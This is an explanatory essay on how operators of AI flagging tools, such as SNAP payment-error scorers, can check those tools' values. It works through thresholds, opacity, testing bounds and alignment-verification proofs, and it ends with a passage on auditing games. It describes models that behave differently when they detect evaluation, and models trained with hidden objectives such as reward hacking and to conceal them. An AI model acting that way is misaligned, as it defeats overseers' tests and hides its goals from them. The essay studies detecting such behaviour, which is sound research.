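# Can operators verify the values of AI systems that evaluate people and programmes?

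## What a flagging tool's values are and why operators have to check them

The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to act on the goals and values people intend. Nobody can write those goals down in full, so developers give the system something narrower, such as a number to maximise or labelled examples to imitate. The system can do very well by that standard while doing things its developers did not want. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that misalignment already occurs in systems now in use and that existing institutions have to deal with it there, whereas much of the older writing concerns hypothetical machines far more capable than people.

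A flagging tool marks, or flags, a person, case or result as unfavourable or in need of investigation. It might flag a benefit claim as probably containing an error, an applicant as a poor match, or an interview as suggesting that a training scheme failed. The operator is the body or person that runs the tool and is responsible for its use, such as a benefits agency, an employer or an evaluator.

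A flagging tool's values are what its outputs treat as bad and how heavily they weigh each kind of error for different groups of people. The term does not imply that the tool has feelings or is conscious. A false alarm is an error in which the tool flags a case that was in order, and a missed case is one in which it does not flag a case that had a problem. If a tool raises forty false alarms for every real error it finds, and nearly all the false alarms are among families with irregular wages, it has values in this sense, whether or not anyone chose them.

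### Two families of tool

Developers build a scoring model by fitting a statistical model to records of past cases whose outcomes they know. They then use it to give each new case a numerical score, and the tool flags cases that score above a chosen threshold.

Developers train language models on text to read and write language. The operator supplies a document and an instruction, and the model returns a category, a ranking or a paragraph of reasons. Employers can use one to rank applicants, and evaluators can use one to code interviews, or sort what people said into categories. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat both families together because decision-makers can use the obscurity of either to avoid answering for their choices.

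American food assistance is a good example of these tools in use. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), widely known as food stamps, helps roughly 36 million people buy groceries, and the federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits. Blake explains in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of that cost. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. In November 2026 Marketplace, a US radio programme, reported that states were spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to catch errors before benefits go out.

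Nevada has spent about $1 million on a scoring product from the software company SAS. In its announcement, SAS (2026) says that monthly risk scores let caseworkers start with the decisions that are most likely to be wrong and have the most money at stake. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning, and Democratic members of Congress raised questions about the plan (WLRN, *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI*, 2026).

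Michigan's tool reviews cases before the state approves them. It runs on Google's Vertex AI, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Vertex AI hosts both generative models and other machine learning, so the platform's name doesn't show which kind the tool is. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health department, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the tool had made 17,500 reviews in three months, and he cited more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links that sum to about 1,500 case reads, or about $100 a read, whereas Blake links it to all 17,500, or less than $9 a read. Both accounts describe only potential errors, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly.

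Governments use such tools outside benefits too. Canada has an algorithmic triage system for visa applications, the subject of *Is This Not Enough?* (2026).

### Where the values enter

Values get into a flagging tool at four places, and an operator may have had a say in only one or two of them.

The earliest is the proxy target, the measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of what the operator cares about. A food-stamp agency presumably cares that every eligible household receives the right amount, but the new law penalises the payment error rate. That rate includes overpayments and underpayments, most of them honest mistakes, but leaves out eligible families whom the state wrongly turned away. ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter from the civil-rights organisation to the state health department, argues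 that states therefore have a reason to err on the side of denial. The letter makes a good case that this incentive exists. It offers no evidence that Michigan's tool has pushed caseworkers towards denials, because it was written to request the records that might show this. Still, even a model that predicted payment errors perfectly would not help find wrongful refusals, and proxy targets in other fields have failed in a similar way.

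The training data also shape a tool's values. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 claims each, and 100 claims in each contain an error. Investigators have examined 400 claims from the first neighbourhood and 100 from the second, chosen at random within each, and have found 40 errors in the first and 10 in the second. If the developers count every unexamined claim as correct, the model will learn that claims from the first neighbourhood go wrong four times as often, although the true rates are equal. The difference reflects where investigators looked, and if they then use the model's flags to decide where to look next, the gap in the records will persist. Cofone and Strandburg recall a real case from hiring, in which Amazon developed a CV-screening model that was supposed to make selection more neutral but systematically disadvantaged women.

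The threshold is the one place where the weighing of errors takes the form of a number. Take a case with probability p of containing an error. Let C_false stand for how bad a false alarm is, and C_missed for how bad a missed case is, with correct decisions costing nothing. If the agency flags the case, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_false. If the agency lets it pass, the expected harm is p × C_missed. Flagging does less harm when

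(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

and rearranging this gives the rule: flag when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If an agency holds that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm (again an invented figure), the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. At a probability of 0.30, flagging has an expected harm of 0.70 and passing has one of 1.20, so the agency should flag the case. At 0.10, flagging has an expected harm of 0.90 and passing has one of 0.40, so the agency should let the case pass.

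The same rule can be used to work out the weighting from the threshold. For a threshold t, the implied weighting C_missed / C_false equals (1 − t) / t, so anyone who finds a tool set at 0.20 can infer that its setting treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.50 implies that the two errors are equally bad, so an agency that accepts 0.50 because it came with the software has adopted that weighting, possibly without discussing it.

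A threshold of 0.20 implies a weighting of 4 to 1 only if the score is a true probability. If only 10 per cent of the cases that score 0.20 contain an error, the actual weighting is 9 to 1. If scores are inflated in this way only for claimants whose documents are in a second language, the tool applies 9 to 1 to them and 4 to 1 to everyone else, even though the threshold is the same for all.

Staffing also makes a threshold harder to interpret. An agency with enough reviewers for 500 cases a month may flag the 500 highest scores, in which case the threshold reflects the budget as much as anyone's judgement of harm. Missed cases also differ in cost. Knezek told the Michigan senators that households of one or two people account for the largest number of errors, while bigger households account for the largest errors in dollars. An agency that wanted fewer errors would tend to look hardest at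 small households, and one that wanted to save the most money would tend to look at large families. Nevada's caseworkers can consider both the likelihood of an error and the dollars involved, and the weight given to each is a choice about whom to scrutinise.

Finally, a tool's values can come from training itself, which can leave a model with dispositions that nobody specified. This matters most for language models. Developers train one on an enormous body of text and then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers. The resulting model may have tendencies such as reading guarded praise as criticism or finding fluent applicants more credible. An operator's instruction to "mark answers that report harm from the programme" only partly determines what the tool flags. The rest depends on the model's tendencies, including, in an evaluation, much of the standard for judging a programme's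 result as bad.

LaCroix holds that an AI system has no inherent values, only objective functions that people have programmed. This is close to true of a scoring model but fits a language model less well, because training towards one objective can produce habits that the objective did not specify. Alignment researchers distinguish outer misalignment, where the objective itself is wrong, from inner misalignment, where the trained model has a goal that differs from its training objective. A hidden objective, a goal that shapes a model's behaviour without the operator's knowledge, would be an especially serious case.

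### Whose values the tool should follow

An operator who wants to check a tool against "the intended values" has to say which values those are. Philosophers working on alignment distinguish several things that people conflate in ordinary speech. A system might follow people's literal instructions or the intentions behind them. It might follow the preferences their behaviour reveals, or those they would have with better information and clearer thinking. It might serve their interests, which can differ from all of these, or it might conform to moral values, meaning principles about what ought to happen.

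A benefits agency's instructions can differ from its intentions, preferences and values. Suppose the agency instructs its tool to flag every file in which two income figures disagree. The tool obeys when it flags a woman whose employer rounds her pay to the nearest dollar, but the flag is a mistake by the standard of the agency's intention, which was to find disagreements large enough to change a benefit. A tool that learned the agency's preferences from old files might copy the caseworkers' habit of putting off the thick ones. The agency's stated values might include the principle that nobody eligible should go hungry because of complicated paperwork, and a tool could follow the instruction perfectly while violating that principle every day.

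Even a tool that does exactly what its operator intends may serve other people badly. Cofone and Strandburg describe public bodies, and some private ones, as agents of the public who may design or run a system to suit themselves. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who has interests of their own. LaCroix applies the same framework to the AI system and concludes that alignment is always alignment for someone, to some degree and by some standard. He describes three axes of misalignment: the objective can be wrong, the people in charge can lack information about what the system does, and the people with a stake in it can want different things. Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on the others.

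If a food-stamp tool halved overpayments but doubled wrongful refusals, it would become better aligned with the state treasury's interests and worse aligned with applicants' interests. Measuring the tool further cannot settle whose interests should count for more, because that is a political question. But whether the tool applies the values its operator has publicly committed to is a factual question that evidence can help answer.

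Federal officials have made states partly responsible for producing that evidence. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a USDA Food and Nutrition Service memo to state agencies, asks them to seek approval before they use AI of this kind and to show how its design and use mitigate bias. They must also explain how they expect it to affect access to the programme, and describe how they will audit individual actions and monitor accuracy and equity. The ACLU of Michigan has requested any such submission the state has made.

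### What stands in the way of looking inside

One question in the same letter is whether the staff who review flags can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. A tool is opaque to its operators when they cannot see or understand how it produced an output. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

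Concealment means that a developer or agency withholds the training data, code or other components, often as trade secrets. Disclosure removes this source of opacity. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend. A reviewer with statistical training could assess its statistical method if the vendor allowed access.

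Technical illiteracy means that the reader lacks the skill to understand the system. Publishing a scoring model's code does not by itself help a caseworker who cannot read code, but it lets the agency or its critics bring in someone who can.

Cognitive mismatch comes from a model's scale and the way it works. A machine-learning model may combine a very large number of variables in a calculation that corresponds to no chain of reasons a person would recognise. Disclosure does not remove this mismatch. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) observes that in many situations source code adds little to an explanation. The code of a learning system mostly describes how the model is to learn, while the model's behaviour depends on the resulting numerical weights. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people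 competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to examine all of it in practice, because it has too many nodes and weights.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) suggests that systems built to explain themselves could ease both the lack of skill and the mismatch, which would help a caseworker. But such an explanation is another output of the system, and somebody has to check that it describes what the model did.

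Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the problem is technical. Cofone and Strandburg think technical opacity is overstated, because developers can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, including the characteristics of its training data and its error rates. Rost hypothesises, from six cases that he rated alone, that disclosure becomes less useful as systems become more capable. He also notes that recent frontier models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. The two positions are largely compatible, because Cofone and Strandburg are mainly concerned with secrets that decision-makers choose to keep, while Rost's strongest claims concern the most advanced models. Rost's concerns therefore apply more to a food-stamp agency that hands its files to a large language model than to one with a conventional scoring model, which is closer to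 the situation Cofone and Strandburg describe.

### The argument from opacity to doubt

The worry about opaque tools can be set out as an argument:

1. The operator does not know how the tool produced its flags.
2. Different mechanisms could have produced the same flags, and some of them apply values other than the intended ones.
3. The flags alone do not show which mechanism is at work.
4. The only way to rule out the wrong values is to understand the mechanism.
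5. So the operator cannot be sure that the tool follows the intended values.

The first step is true of many operators for at least one of Burrell's reasons. The second follows from the four places where values enter. A model that has learned which claims contain errors may flag many of the same files as one that has learned where investigators used to look. The third is plausible for one flag or a handful.

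Step 4 is the one that needs evidence, because the argument fails if values can be checked without understanding the mechanism, however opaque the tool is. Medicine gives some reason to think this is possible, since doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they do not fully understand because trials have measured the effects. The threshold rule is a small example from flagging tools. An analyst who knows the threshold and how often cases near it really contained errors can compute the weighting of false alarms against missed cases without knowing how the model arrives at its scores.

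Cofone and Strandburg base a legal proposal on a similar idea. They recommend examining a system's error profile, meaning how its errors divide between false alarms and missed cases and between social groups. A strongly lopsided profile, or large disparities between groups, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could rebut. Operators can release these figures without revealing trade secrets or helping applicants game the system. The profile is only a trigger for investigation, though, and the case for it is legal and theoretical. A good profile shows only that the errors someone managed to count were evenly spread.

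Other considerations favour step 4. A tool's record covers only the cases it has processed, and two mechanisms that gave the same results on all of them may differ on the next. Some errors also leave little trace. A wrongful refusal, for example, may never appear in the figures as a mistake if the family gives up. LaCroix argues that even a system with a perfectly specified objective can fail to be aligned if people cannot effectively monitor or verify its outputs. Language models may also behave differently under test than in use, whereas a conventional scoring model gives the same record the same score in both settings.

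Understanding how the tool works would not be enough either. An agency could publish a five-line formula that every caseworker understood, and the formula could still predict the wrong thing. To find that out, someone would have to compare its flags with what happened to the households concerned.

The evidence an operator needs also depends on what it has to establish. Verification, in the strict sense, means gathering enough evidence to rule out that the system applies values other than the intended ones. Few agencies need to go that far before they act on a flag. A careful review of a large enough random sample of files could show whether a tool raises more false alarms on files with translated documents than on others, without anyone examining the model's internals. But no sample of past files can establish the far broader claim that the tool will treat every future applicant as the agency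 intends.

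## Proofs about what testing can and cannot establish

### How much a run of clean tests shows

When an agency tests its tool on a random sample of files and finds no failures, it can work out how high the true failure rate might still be. Let p be the share of all cases on which the tool fails. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

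(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p the left-hand side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the solution is p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, more than 95 per cent of such runs would contain at least one failure.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate for large n. They add that the standard formula for such bounds does not work when nobody has seen a failure. It calculates the margin of error from the observed failure rate, so a rate of zero gives a margin of zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

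Suppose an agency runs 3,000 tests without a failure. The upper bound on the tool's failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, so it could still fail in 100 of the next 100,000 cases. If only 60 of the tests concerned claimants from a minority group, the bound for that group is 3/60, or about 5 per cent. In a caseload with the same make-up, the group would account for 2,000 of the 100,000 cases, and 5 per cent of 2,000 is 100. All 100 possible failures could therefore fall on this group. To bring the group's bound down to 0.1 per cent, the agency would need 3,000 tests without a failure from the group itself. To get that many, it would have to test about 150,000 files at random or deliberately pick more of the group's files.

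The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. An agency that has run 3,000 clean tests on one tool and 300 on another has no reason to think the second fails ten times as often. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic, and that people who use the rule to compare options can reach incoherent assessments.

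The calculation also rests on conditions that an agency can easily break. The test cases have to resemble the live ones, which in practice means drawing them at random from the cases the tool will handle. The tests have to be independent, so ten lightly edited copies of one file don't count as ten tests. Reviewers also have to recognise failures. If they notice only half of the wrong flags, a clean run of 3,000 tests supports a bound of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1.

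An operator can support a claim such as "this tool fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases like these" by testing a sample of cases, without understanding how the tool works. Whether behaviour can also reveal the values that produced it is a harder question. The operator would need to know those values to predict the tool's flags on cases unlike those in the sample.

### Why the same behaviour fits many values

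Computer scientists have studied this question under the name of inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what an agent is pursuing from what it does. They describe the agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. They describe its values as a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible one. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, restate the condition as follows. A list of rewards R, one for each situation, fits the policy π exactly when

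(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from each situation to the next, under the policy and under the action a, and I is the identity matrix. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The expression (I − γP_π)^(−1) R is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation if it follows its policy. The inequality therefore means that the action the policy chooses leads, on average, to a situation at least as good as any other action would.

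Many reward functions satisfy this condition. One is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. Any solution multiplied by a positive number is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change how a reward function ranks outcomes, but other solutions can rank them differently and still be consistent with the same actions.

More varied observations sometimes narrow the set. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They then show how to recover it for agents that also gain something from keeping their choices random. The observer must see these agents pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different values of γ. The randomness helps because how often an agent makes each choice indicates how much better that choice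 is than the alternatives. But the method works only if the observer knows that the agent chooses in this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer does not know how good the agent is at getting what it wants. Their subject is how a machine could learn people's preferences by watching them, and people make systematic mistakes. They model the agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. They define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Giving −p the reward −R therefore reverses the sign twice and leads back to the original behaviour:

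(−p)(−R) = p(R)

If p is perfectly rational, then −p is perfectly anti-rational and always chooses the worst option by its own standard. A rational agent that wants R and an anti-rational agent that wants the opposite of R act identically in every situation, so no amount of observation can tell them apart.

The threshold rule for flagging has the same ambiguity. An agency that treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm flags every case above 0.20. So does an agency that regards both errors as benefits, values a missed case four times as much as a false alarm, and always picks the option it considers worse. We can infer a 4 to 1 weighting from a threshold of 0.20 only if we assume that whoever set the threshold was trying to avoid errors.

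The second agency sounds absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simpler explanations does not rule it out. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Going from (p, R) to (−p, −R) takes only a double negation, so the two explanations have almost the same length in any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Some of the simplest explanations are also ones that nobody would accept, such as a reward of zero combined with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. They conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

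They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People make such assumptions about one another and often agree, and an operator usually has some grounds for making them too. Developers fitted the scoring model to reduce errors on past files, which is good evidence that it isn't an anti-rational system with mistakes as its goal. Claimants would notice no difference between two systems that gave the same flags on every possible file. The choice of explanation matters when someone uses it to predict what the tool will do after a change or on untested files.

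The more practical worry is how a tool treats files outside the test. Suppose an agency tries two tools on the same 500 files. Tool A flags a claim when the declared pay differs from the employer's record by enough to change the benefit. Tool B flags a claim when the household's earnings move by more than a quarter from one month to the next. In this sample, the households with unsteady earnings happen to be the same ones whose claims contain errors. Both tools therefore flag the same 40 files and match the investigators' findings on every file.

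Then a large hotel starts to send exact payroll data to the agency. Its seasonal staff still have unsteady earnings, but their claims are now correct. Tool A passes these claims and tool B flags them all. Tool B also passes the claim of a salaried man who has left a steady second job off his form. The 500 clean tests had put a ceiling of 0.6 per cent on each tool's failure rate, but only for a caseload like the one in the sample, and the hotel's new system changed the caseload.

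Tool B could be a poor detector of errors or a good detector of irregular wages, much the kind of ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The agency could tell tools A and B apart by adding test files with unsteady earnings and no errors, but somebody would first have to think of tool B. There are usually too many alternative rules to think of them all. If a file consisted of ten yes-or-no answers, there would be 1,024 possible files. An agency that tested 1,000 of them would leave 24 untested, and 2^24 rules, or about 16.8 million, would agree on every file it had tested. Most of those rules are so complicated that ordinary training is unlikely to produce them, so a preference for simple rules helps to narrow the field, but it doesn't help to choose between A and B, which are about equally simple.

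### Tools that respond to signs of a test

Tool B failed because the caseload changed. A tool can also fail because something about the test affects its behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what any finite test can identify when this can happen.

He calls a finite test protocol an evaluation regime, E. It could be a benchmark, a set of adversarial questions or an agency's 3,000 files. Under any regime, the evaluator can observe only a limited set of interactions. A hypothesis, θ, specifies how the system behaves in all possible interactions, observed or not. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal, Z, that carries information about the regime. Despite the name, the system doesn't have to realise that anyone is testing it. The signal could be a standard opening line in the test files or an unusual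 mix of cases, and the system may respond to it simply because its behaviour is fragile.

Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. Santos-Grueiro counts a hypothesis as verifiable under E only if no other hypothesis is indistinguishable from it. His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of interactions.
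2. The possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on the signal.
3. At least two of the possible hypotheses lead to the same behaviour throughout the test and to different behaviour elsewhere.

Therefore, no decision rule based on the results of such a test can do better than chance at telling those two hypotheses apart. The probability of each observed exchange is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the system's responses, averaged over the possible signals. The system responds the same way under both hypotheses at every step of the test, so each exchange is equally probable under both.

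The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Tools A and B satisfy it even without a signal, since they agree on the 500 files and differ on the hotel's file. The signal adds a reason for the difference to line up with the boundary between test and use. An evaluator who runs more tests of the same sort would eventually find an ordinary blind spot, but a system that responds to the format of the tests will keep passing them.

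A simulation in the same paper shows how large the gap can be. An agent has to cross a grid with patches of lava. Visible guardrails always mark the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in the deployment layouts. Santos-Grueiro ran 100,000 episodes for each agent in each setting. In testing, a robust agent, which avoids lava with or without guardrails, failed in 0.009 per cent of episodes, and a conditional agent, which takes a risky short cut when it sees few guardrails, failed in 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the robust agent failed in 0.024 per cent of episodes and the conditional agent in about 48 per cent. He designed the agents to behave this way, so the figures illustrate the theorem and are not evidence about real tools. He also demonstrates that a small open language model can follow one policy under an explicit evaluation signal and another without it, but a purpose-built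 model cannot show how often ordinary training produces this behaviour.

How far the two settings can diverge depends on how much the system can learn about which one it is in. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

Here R stands for the setting (test or deployment), not a reward as before. Z now covers everything the system can observe, and I(Z; R) measures how much information those observations carry about the setting. V is the largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any response. Suppose, as an invented example, that I(Z; R) is 0.005, on a scale where certainty about the setting would be about 0.69. The probability of a flag could then differ between test and use by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. Even a little information about the setting therefore allows a sizeable difference, though the bound is zero if the observations carry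 none.

An agency can get close to zero by letting the tool process its live caseload as usual and only then drawing a random sample of files for review. Nothing in the files could have marked the ones reviewers would check, because they had not been chosen when the tool made its decisions. The rule of three requires the same condition, so an agency that tests its tool on specially prepared files loses both guarantees. The drawback is that the tool's mistakes reach real claimants unless someone reviews the flags first.

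Santos-Grueiro does not claim that behavioural testing is useless, that a system which passes is deceiving anyone, or that benchmarks are badly designed. A benchmark can validly measure performance within its own regime, but that performance does not prove a property that holds everywhere. He also accepts that evaluators might be able to identify a system's hypothesis if the range of possible systems were severely restricted, for example to models that cannot represent context. A conventional scoring model that reads a fixed set of fields is much closer to this than a language model is, though a field such as the date of the claim could still signal a test if all the test files came from one year.

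He concludes that alignment frameworks must include evidence from inside the model, such as records of its internal activity, because two systems can give the same answers through different computations. The theorem supports the weaker claim that behaviour in a finite test is not enough by itself. He acknowledges that current methods for reading a model's internals may not be good enough to give robust guarantees.

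### Whether alignment is undecidable

A tool's complete code and numerical weights determine what it will do with every possible file, so an operator who has them has, in principle, all the evidence there could be. Several researchers have argued that even this is not enough to verify the tool's values. They rely on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

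*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no program can examine the code of every AI system and correctly report whether all its outputs are acceptable. An output is acceptable if a judge, a function that takes an input and an output, returns "true". Suppose a program that could do this, a verifier, existed. Someone could then write a system that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the system's own code. The system produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it, and only acceptable outputs if the verifier rejects it. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Rice's theorem gives the general result that no program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

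Melo and colleagues explain that the theorem rules out only a single method that works for arbitrary programs, including ones written to defeat it. An agency has to check just one particular tool, and it can choose one that is easy to check. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, so it always stops. If its input also has a fixed length of L bits, there are only 2^L possible inputs. Someone could in principle run all of them past the judge, so the question is decidable.

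The obstacle then is the amount of computation. A scorecard with 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible files, and an ordinary computer could check them all. A file of just 300 bits, which is less than a line of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible versions. Melo and colleagues mention an approach that needs less computation, which is to check each region into which a network divides its inputs instead of each input. They prefer to build systems from components with proven properties. One of their designs runs the judge on every output and replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless default.

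Language models bring back part of the problem. A model that writes until it produces an end marker is not guaranteed to stop, so developers impose a maximum length. Putting the model in a loop, as developers do to build agents for long tasks, removes the guarantee again unless the loop also has a limit. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend that designers make every system reach a final state within a manageable number of steps. They stress that this makes alignment checkable but does not make the system aligned, and that their article restates established theorems.

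For a benefits agency, the bigger difficulty is writing the judge, the function that checks the tool's flags. A judge that could determine whether each flag was correct would make the flagging tool unnecessary. The agency can write narrower judges, such as one that rejects any flag on a complete file whose income figures agree. A proof or filter based on that judge would guarantee compliance with that one rule. But adding more rules could not capture everything the agency cares about, partly because some common measures of fairness cannot all hold at once.

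### When a short list of questions is enough

Brown and colleagues prove a positive result. They set out to design a small set of questions, something like a driving test, that would show whether a machine shares a person's values. They call a machine aligned to within ε if, from every starting situation, its behaviour earns at most ε less reward than the best possible behaviour, as measured by the person's own reward function. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

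The paper's main theorem shows that a short test can establish exact alignment under two assumptions. The first is that the machine is rational, meaning that it always chooses an action that is best according to some reward function. The second is that the machine's reward and the person's reward are weighted sums of the same known features. The tester can then ask for the machine's weights directly, for its rewards or estimates of future reward in particular situations, or for its preference between two courses of action.

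For each situation, the tester compares an action that is best by the person's standard with one that is not, and calculates how much more of each feature the better action would bring about. The machine passes if its own weights give each of these differences a positive total. Any action that is best by the machine's weights is then also best by the person's standard. Because the totals must be positive, the test excludes the reward of zero that satisfied Ng and Russell's condition. With k features, the tester needs to ask for the machine's reward in at most k situations.

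The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical flagging tool that weighs only false alarms and missed cases and has the true probability of error for each file. The agency wants a missed case to count for between three and five times as much as a false alarm. By the threshold rule, a weighting of 3 to 1 puts the threshold at 0.25, and 5 to 1 puts it at about 0.17. The agency therefore tests the tool on one file at each of these probabilities. If the tool flags the file at 0.25 and passes the one at 0.17, its weighting must be in the acceptable range. Because the tool is assumed to be rational, these two decisions also settle what it will do with every file outside the narrow band between those probabilities.

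Brown and colleagues ran experiments on small grids and in a driving simulator. On one grid, a machine had to reach a goal without entering water, and two questions about its preferences were enough to verify any rational machine. In the driving simulator, they inferred a person's values from choices between pairs of routes. When a simulated person made the choices, the best tests classified every machine correctly, and one of them needed only six questions out of the 100 choices collected. A pilot with real people's choices produced a test that was 72 per cent accurate. Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can establish approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments that share the same reward. However, each "question" requires the tester to construct any environment they choose and observe the machine's entire behaviour in it.

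Most real flagging tools break at least one of the assumptions. The assumption of shared features, which Brown and colleagues call their biggest, fails if the tool relies on something the agency hasn't listed. Tool B, for example, responds to unsteady earnings, which a test limited to false alarms and missed cases would not cover. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as a neural network can make them, that some machines can detect when they lack a feature, and that an approximate match may be good enough. These points are reasonable for a robot that its owners are training, but they help less when an agency has bought a finished product and can't see which features it uses.

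The system may also not be rational. No single weighting of the two errors describes a scoring model that inflates the scores of claimants with translated documents, and the agency's two questions would give a misleading answer if both files happened to be in English. A language model may also answer the same question differently when the wording changes, or respond to signs that it is being tested. Its answers would then be a poor guide to the choices it makes in actual use.

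Many vendors provide only the flags. Brown and colleagues prove that nobody can verify exact alignment from a finite number of observed actions if the machine might be acting at random. A tool that tossed a coin for every file would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a ten-file test. The proof applies to a language model whose answers vary between runs, but not to a scoring model that always gives the same file the same score. With that kind of model, the difficulty is the number of possible files.

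The method also requires the agency to state its values as weights, or to make enough consistent choices that the weights can be inferred. Few agencies have decided how many wrongly delayed families are as bad as one overpayment. An agency that has could use the two-question test on the part of its system that meets the assumptions, such as a fixed threshold applied to scores that have been checked for accuracy separately in each group.

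## Experiments in which auditors search for a planted objective

An agency that cannot look inside its AI tool can still hire auditors to search for unintended values. The reliability of their report depends on how often such auditors find the unintended values that are present, which an ordinary audit cannot show. If they find nothing, the tool may have no such values or the auditors may have missed them. To measure how often auditors succeed, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, give it to auditors who do not know what the objective is, and compare the auditors' conclusions with the planted objective.

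Marks and colleagues proposed these "auditing games" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They used a language model with a secret goal of reward hacking, or earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the goal. Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for three successes out of four runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. Participants also couldn't play again once they knew the answer.

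### Automated auditors

To get more attempts, researchers replaced the human teams with agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three of them. The first could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of a model's internal activity. It won the game that Marks and colleagues had set in 13 per cent of attempts. One weakness was that it tended to stick with an early idea. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. That figure may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing it.

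The second agent had an easier job because a researcher named the behaviour it had to build a test for, such as excessive agreement with the user. In 88 per cent of runs, the test told models with the behaviour apart from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with each target and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it marked as possibly worrying. The three rates are not strictly comparable because the targets differed, but they suggest that auditors do much better when the operator can tell them what to look for.

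Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of targets. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked. An auditing agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of the ten was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. Its success rate varied widely with the tools it had:

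| What the auditing agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a separate automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
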